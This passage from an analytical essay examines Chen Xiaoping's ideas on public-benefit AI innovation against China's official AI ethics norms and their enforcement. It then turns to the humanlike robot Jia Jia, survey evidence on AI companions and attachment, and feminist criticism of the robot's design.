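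- *借“数智”之力，释放银发经济新活力*, a June 2026 commentary on the news site Huanqiu, would put the infrastructure of smart care into public budgets. Money would go first to rural areas and old neighbourhoods, with free monitoring devices for the destitute and the severely disabled. Public services would help a consumer market to grow, and part of the industry's returns would then flow back into care.
- Cai Fang (2025), in *人工智能时代的社会保障*, starts from Schumpeter's own idea of creative destruction, in which new industries destroy old ones. Cai expects AI to raise productivity while disrupting jobs and widening inequality. The remedy is for government to spend a larger share of national income on social needs and to make social security universal, with AI's higher productivity helping to support the cost.

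Both proposals raise a problem for Chen. In the farmer example, the health fund could pay the missing 250 yuan and still save 150. An ordinary firm would then supply the monitor for an ordinary profit, with no need for a new model of innovation. Public money can cover what customers cannot pay, and binding codes can deal with the sale of their data.

Chen's best reply is probably that both remedies come late. A health fund can buy only monitors that someone has already developed, and a regulator has to notice a practice before forbidding it. Developers who cared about social benefit from the start would choose different problems and avoid some of the harms before writing any code. This is a reasonable case for using gongyi innovation to choose research projects, but a weaker one for replacing commercial innovation across the economy, where public funding and regulation can achieve much of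 the same benefit.

### China's official principles and norms

Two official documents largely overlap with Chen's mission and rules. The first, the national expert committee's June 2019 list of eight principles, includes fairness, privacy and security, as well as harmony and friendliness, inclusion and sharing, and open cooperation. Like Chen's mission, the principles of harmony and sharing go beyond restraint.

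The principles appeared within a week of Chen's Xinhua interview, too soon for the interview to have shaped them. A report from China's electronics standards institute, published that April, had already proposed the principle that AI should serve fundamental human interests.

The same committee issued the second document, *新一代人工智能伦理规范*, in September 2021. It sets six basic requirements: advance human well-being, promote fairness, protect privacy and security, keep AI controllable and trustworthy, strengthen responsibility, and improve people's understanding of ethics. Eighteen specific requirements cover the management, development, supply and use of AI.

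The norms cover the care robot in much more detail than Chen's outline does. Its supplier must tell users that the product contains AI, label what it can and cannot do, and make the AI easy to switch off. Using personal data requires informed consent, and its handling must be lawful, proper, necessary and honest. Suppliers must also plan for emergencies and for compensating losses. Vulnerable people should receive help and, where they need it, an alternative to the AI service, which would matter to an old person who does not want a robot.

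The structure resembles Chen's three levels. Well-being comes first among six basic requirements, more specific rules follow, and article 24 allows government departments, companies, universities and associations to write more detailed norms of their own. However, Chen places the mission above every rule rather than first among several requirements, and Chen's bottom level is compulsory, while the norms under article 24 are optional.

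The norms name no individual contributors, and nothing in their text connects them with Chen. The resemblance could easily come from both drawing on the same national debate. Official policy has since moved further in Chen's direction. Legal Daily's *智能向善的新解法* (2025) reports that China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 made "AI for good" the stated purpose of AI development.

### The problem of enforcement

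The 2021 norms prohibit illegal and harmful uses of AI and call for a system of accountability, but they set no penalties. The committee that issued them only interprets them and guides their implementation. Chen's bottom level would need someone with the power to punish firms that break the code, because otherwise it isn't compulsory. The law that China is now preparing to draft could provide that power.

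Gongyi innovation is harder to enforce than a product standard because "social benefit" is easy to claim. In a January 2025 journal issue on the ethical governance of AI, Yang Jin and Du Yanyong write about "ethics washing", meaning ethical commitments with either hypocritical motives or false results. A firm could give twenty robots to a nursing home, describe its whole business as gongyi innovation and keep selling its customers' data.

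A public body that pays for care technology could prevent some of this. It could pay the firm for each person served who could not otherwise have afforded the device, write the privacy standard into the contract, and stop paying if the firm broke it. The body would then enforce the standard as well as fund the technology, and the firm would have a financial reason to comply.

But a public funder has its own reasons to want the data. The Huanqiu commentary that proposes free monitors also proposes continuously updated profiles of older people, built from the records of several government departments, to direct subsidies to those who need them. The profiles might help officials find the farmer whom the market missed, but they would also give officials a detailed picture of the farmer's life. The firm's contract would not limit how officials used that information. Zhu Hui and Wu Zirui (2026),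 in *人工智能+中国式养老的理论转向、算法风险与赋能路径*, count the governance of algorithms among the sources of risk in elderly care, alongside the algorithms and their use. An independent body would therefore have to check the funder as well as the firm.

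## How people relate to humanlike robots

Someone who lives with a care robot will probably talk to it and may become fond of it. Chen's views on such attachments draw on Jia Jia, a robot his laboratory built for conversation and made to look like a young woman.

### Jia Jia in public

USTC unveiled Jia Jia in Hefei in April 2016, after three years of work. The university's newspaper classed it as a 特有体验交互机器人, roughly "an interactive robot that offers a distinctive experience". It had a basic ability to hold a dialogue, match its lip, face and body movements to its speech, find its way through changing surroundings and use cloud services.

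According to the Daily Mail's *Meet Jia Jia the 'robot goddess'* (2016), the robot welcomed the audience and told photographers that standing too close would make its face look fat. When Chen greeted it, it replied, "Yes my lord, what can I do for you?" Chen called the robot priceless and had no plans yet to mass-produce it. The team first wanted to add deep learning and the ability to recognise facial expressions.

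Press reports disagreed about how lifelike the robot was. RT's *Blade Runner tech no longer fiction as China reveals highly realistic humanoid* (2016) compared it with the artificial humans of the film and said it would be hard to pick out in a crowd. A report from the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2016) described the face as fairly realistic but said the limited movement and stilted speech made it obvious that it was a robot. Photographs may explain part of the difference, since they show the face but not the stiffness.

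A harder test came on 24 April 2017, when the news agency Xinhua invited Jia Jia to talk live over Skype, as a "special reporter", with Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the magazine *Wired*. Kelly had agreed on condition that nobody controlled the content. ECNS's *China's 'Robot Goddess' does live interview with U.S. journalist* (2017) describes several exchanges. When Kelly asked for a song or some music, the robot answered, "You can get them yourself." ECNS called this witty, but a program that had failed to recognise the request could equally have produced it. When Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University, asked its age, the robot answered that a girl's age is a secret. The program had evidently recognised the question, but it gave a stock joke instead of an age.

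Sindonews' *Meet Jiajia, The Chinese Goddess Robot* (2017) was much more critical, reporting that the robot struggled with basic questions, paused for seconds at a time and largely failed to answer Kelly. Chen gave the performance 70 out of 100 and blamed the network for some of the delays and confusion. A bad connection can explain a pause, and perhaps a misheard word, but probably not so many poor answers. The result fits Chen's later argument about closedness, because a conversation with no fixed subject is an open setting.

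*She's only a robot* (Wu, 2017) reported that spectators warmly welcomed Jia Jia at a trade exhibition three weeks later. People evidently did not need to find the robot convincingly human to enjoy its company.

### Neither a person nor a thing

In July 2020 Chen told China Science Daily about experiments in which people met the robot Jia Jia. According to Hou, the participants clearly felt that it was neither a person nor a thing (非人，非物). Chen regarded this as a new kind of human experience and inferred that a third kind of being might appear, alongside persons and things.

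Hou does not report how many people took part, how the laboratory chose them or what it asked them. The questions matter because a participant who says "neither a person nor a thing" unprompted provides better evidence than one who ticks the phrase on a form. The experiment would also need a comparison, since people might feel much the same about a waxwork or a talking doll. It would be useful for someone else to repeat the test, because the team had set out to build a robot that offered a distinctive experience.

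Even if the finding is right, the idea of a third kind of being can cover three separate claims:

- People experience the robot as neither a person nor a thing.
- The robot really is neither.
- People ought to treat it differently from both.

The experiment is direct evidence only about what people experience. A theatre audience can feel that a puppet is alive while knowing that it is wood and cloth, and the feeling does not change the puppet. Two of the philosophers in Hou's survey deny that AI has the inner life that would set it apart from other things. Duan Weiwen called it a "quasi-subject" in 2017 because it imitates the functions of a mind without having self-awareness or free will. Liu Yong'an argued in 2021 that AI lacks conscious experience and that its apparent emotions are only outward behaviour.

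Chen's inference works better if the third kind is a social category. A paper banknote is money because people treat it as money. Robots could likewise acquire their own place in law and custom if enough people gave them one. The experience of people like Jia Jia's visitors would then help create the category, though it wouldn't give the robot any feelings.

Dai Yibin, whose view Hou's survey also covers, holds that AI has no mental states and so cannot be a moral agent, but might still deserve moral consideration as a "quasi-other" that depends on us. Dai limits this consideration to AI that has mastered language and either actively engages with people, as a care robot does with an old person, or has a meaningful relationship with someone.

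It is hard to determine whether such duties are owed to the robot or to the people around it. At the end of 2024, the social robot Moxie stopped working because its maker had closed, and some users, especially children, grieved. The company arguably owed those children a warning and some help. That duty would exist even if Moxie felt nothing, so a relationship with a robot can create duties that are not owed to the robot.

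### Whether people care if the emotion is real

In a philosophy paper of September 2020, Chen argues that scientists and philosophers wrongly assume people care whether the emotions a robot displays are real. According to Hou, Chen believes that people usually do not ask this or carefully distinguish a robot's emotions from a human's. Some of the public may therefore accept emotional robots in the near future. Chen thinks experts could never support this indifference, and asks whether society should accept the people who show it or correct them.

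This seems to conflict with the Jia Jia experiment, whose participants could clearly tell that the robot was not human. But people can know about a difference without caring about it. Someone who cries over a novel knows that its heroine never lived. Telling people that a robot has no feelings therefore helps only those who believed that it did.

Most of the evidence since then concerns chatbots, which have no bodies. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27 per cent of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with language models.

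Some surveys give much higher figures because they count anyone who has tried an AI companion. Four in five people aged 18 to 24 in the UK have interacted with one, according to Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025). Digital Journal reports a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72 per cent had used one at least once and 52 per cent used one a few times a month. On any of these measures, Chen was right that some of the public would accept emotional machines, at least as software, though the prediction was cautious and included no figure for how many people would.

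The reason Chen gave is harder to confirm. *AI Partners and the Search for a New Philosophical Anchoring* supports it. Liberati argues there that early debates about intimacy with AI focused too much on whether machine emotion is authentic and too little on how people live with it. Liberati describes such intimacy, including AI romantic partners and conversations with the chatbot Doubao, as a normal part of daily life in China.

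But some users do keep asking. *Detecting “Ripples” of AI-Human Interaction*, a study of comments on three social media cases, found a "paradox of emotional authenticity", in which AI met people's immediate emotional needs but left them persistently sceptical. This counts against indifference as a general rule, although people who comment online may be unusually interested in the question.

Other users may value the difference between software and people. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) describes a survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. Most of the young people with an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. One likely reason is that a chatbot will not look shocked or tell their classmates. Users who confide in it for that reason know that it is not a person and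 like it partly because of that.

Attitudes also vary too much to support a claim about what people "usually" care about. In the Gallup survey, almost half of Australians with AI companions rated the relationship as high quality, against 12 per cent in Poland, and in most countries the most common rating was medium. Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026) reports that almost half of young adults in six large economies expected AI romance to make people happier over the next decade, compared with a quarter of those aged 55 and over.

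### From chatbots to robots with bodies

A chatbot is cheap, private and always available on the user's phone. A robot costs far more and takes up space at home, but it can share a room with the user and respond to touch. Its body might strengthen the user's attachment, or its clumsy movements might weaken it. The chatbot surveys therefore support Chen's prediction about emotional interaction better than they support a forecast about robots like Jia Jia.

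Companies are trying to sell such robots. Liu Yingnan (刘英楠, 2025) named companion robots as a highlight of a Beijing robot fair in August 2025, where more than 200 companies showed over 1,500 products. XJTLU's *‘Cyber panda’ to offer emotional support* (2026) describes An'an, a robot shaped like a panda cub, in a nursing home in Shenzhen. After a loud bang, it turned to an elderly resident and gently asked whether the noise had frightened her, and she patted it and smiled. The university that helped to develop An'an chose this anecdote, so it is weak evidence of lasting benefit. Still, the panda and the chatbots suggest that people can respond warmly to a machine that looks nothing like a human and lacks the realistic eyes and lips that Jia Jia's builders worked so hard on.

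### Accepting or correcting the attachment

Whether society should worry depends partly on how companions affect their users. In *do ai companions make loneliness worse*, a review on an app maker's website, Moen (2026) summarises experiments in which a short session with a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person. The review also describes a twelve-month study of more than 2,000 adults, in which more use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and lonelier people also turned to chatbots more. Chatbots could therefore relieve loneliness briefly and still increase it over time.

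The Gallup survey found more loneliness among people who used AI as a friend, but its researchers could not tell which caused the other. About 93 per cent of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, which is some reassurance against another of Zhao Tingyang's fears in Hou's survey, that AI might leave people with no need for one another. Young people with none of the kinds of friendship Gallup studied stood out for lacking a trusted adult outside the family, and correcting their attitude to machines would not give them one.

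Chen's choice between accepting and correcting people also leaves out the technology companies. Pan Shuyi and Mou Yi (2026), in *AI「崽崽」與「捏人」實踐*, followed users of Chinese companion chatbots online for a year. Users called making a companion "moulding a person", after the goddess Nüwa, who made humans from clay in Chinese myth. They put much emotional work into shaping the companion's character through conversation. Pan and Mou argue that technology companies exploit this work to train their models, keep their customers and cover up product defects.

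Society could therefore accept users' feelings and still restrict how companies exploit those feelings. A rule could forbid a companion from pleading with a user who wants to leave, or require its maker to refer suicidal users to human help. Children need more protection than adults, who can better judge what a companion is worth to them. *我们还是理性人吗？* (Xin Yanyan et al., 2026) reports that suicides among young users have caused intense controversy in the United States, where lawsuits have named Character.AI and OpenAI.

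### The "goddess" and the ethics of its design

Feminist criticism of Chen concerns the robot Jia Jia. Chen called for ethical guidelines in January 2019, less than three years after presenting Jia Jia, which took the form of a young woman, addressed its maker as "my lord" and was known around the world as a "goddess". On this view, someone who asks a whole field to consider its ethics should also have considered what people learn about women from such a design.

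It is unclear who chose the nickname. RT attributes it to Chen, while other reports use it without naming a source. The criticism applies either way, because the team was responsible for the robot's appearance and the program behind its speech. Besides the "my lord" greeting, Jia Jia joked about looking fat and about keeping a girl's age secret. The Daily Mail also noted that it seemed to hold its head submissively. A robot doesn't need any of these features to hold a conversation or find its way around a room.

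Chen does not appear to have answered the criticism publicly. Advertisements can spread ideas about how women should look and behave, even though nobody mistakes the women in them for people in the room. A robot could do the same, so it is only a partial defence that visitors in the experiment never confused Jia Jia with a human being and therefore might not expect real women to behave like it. It is unknown whether Jia Jia had any such effect, but an experiment could test this by giving the same robot different bodies and phrases.

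Chen later criticised engineers who leave ethics out of a design. That criticism helps explain Jia Jia, but does less to defend it. The robot's builders drew attention to its eye movement, lip synchronisation and navigation. Jia Jia is therefore a good argument for the guidelines Chen wanted, provided that they cover how machines portray people. Rules on privacy and safety alone would allow the same design, because a robot that calls its maker "my lord" can still protect its users' data and never injure anyone.
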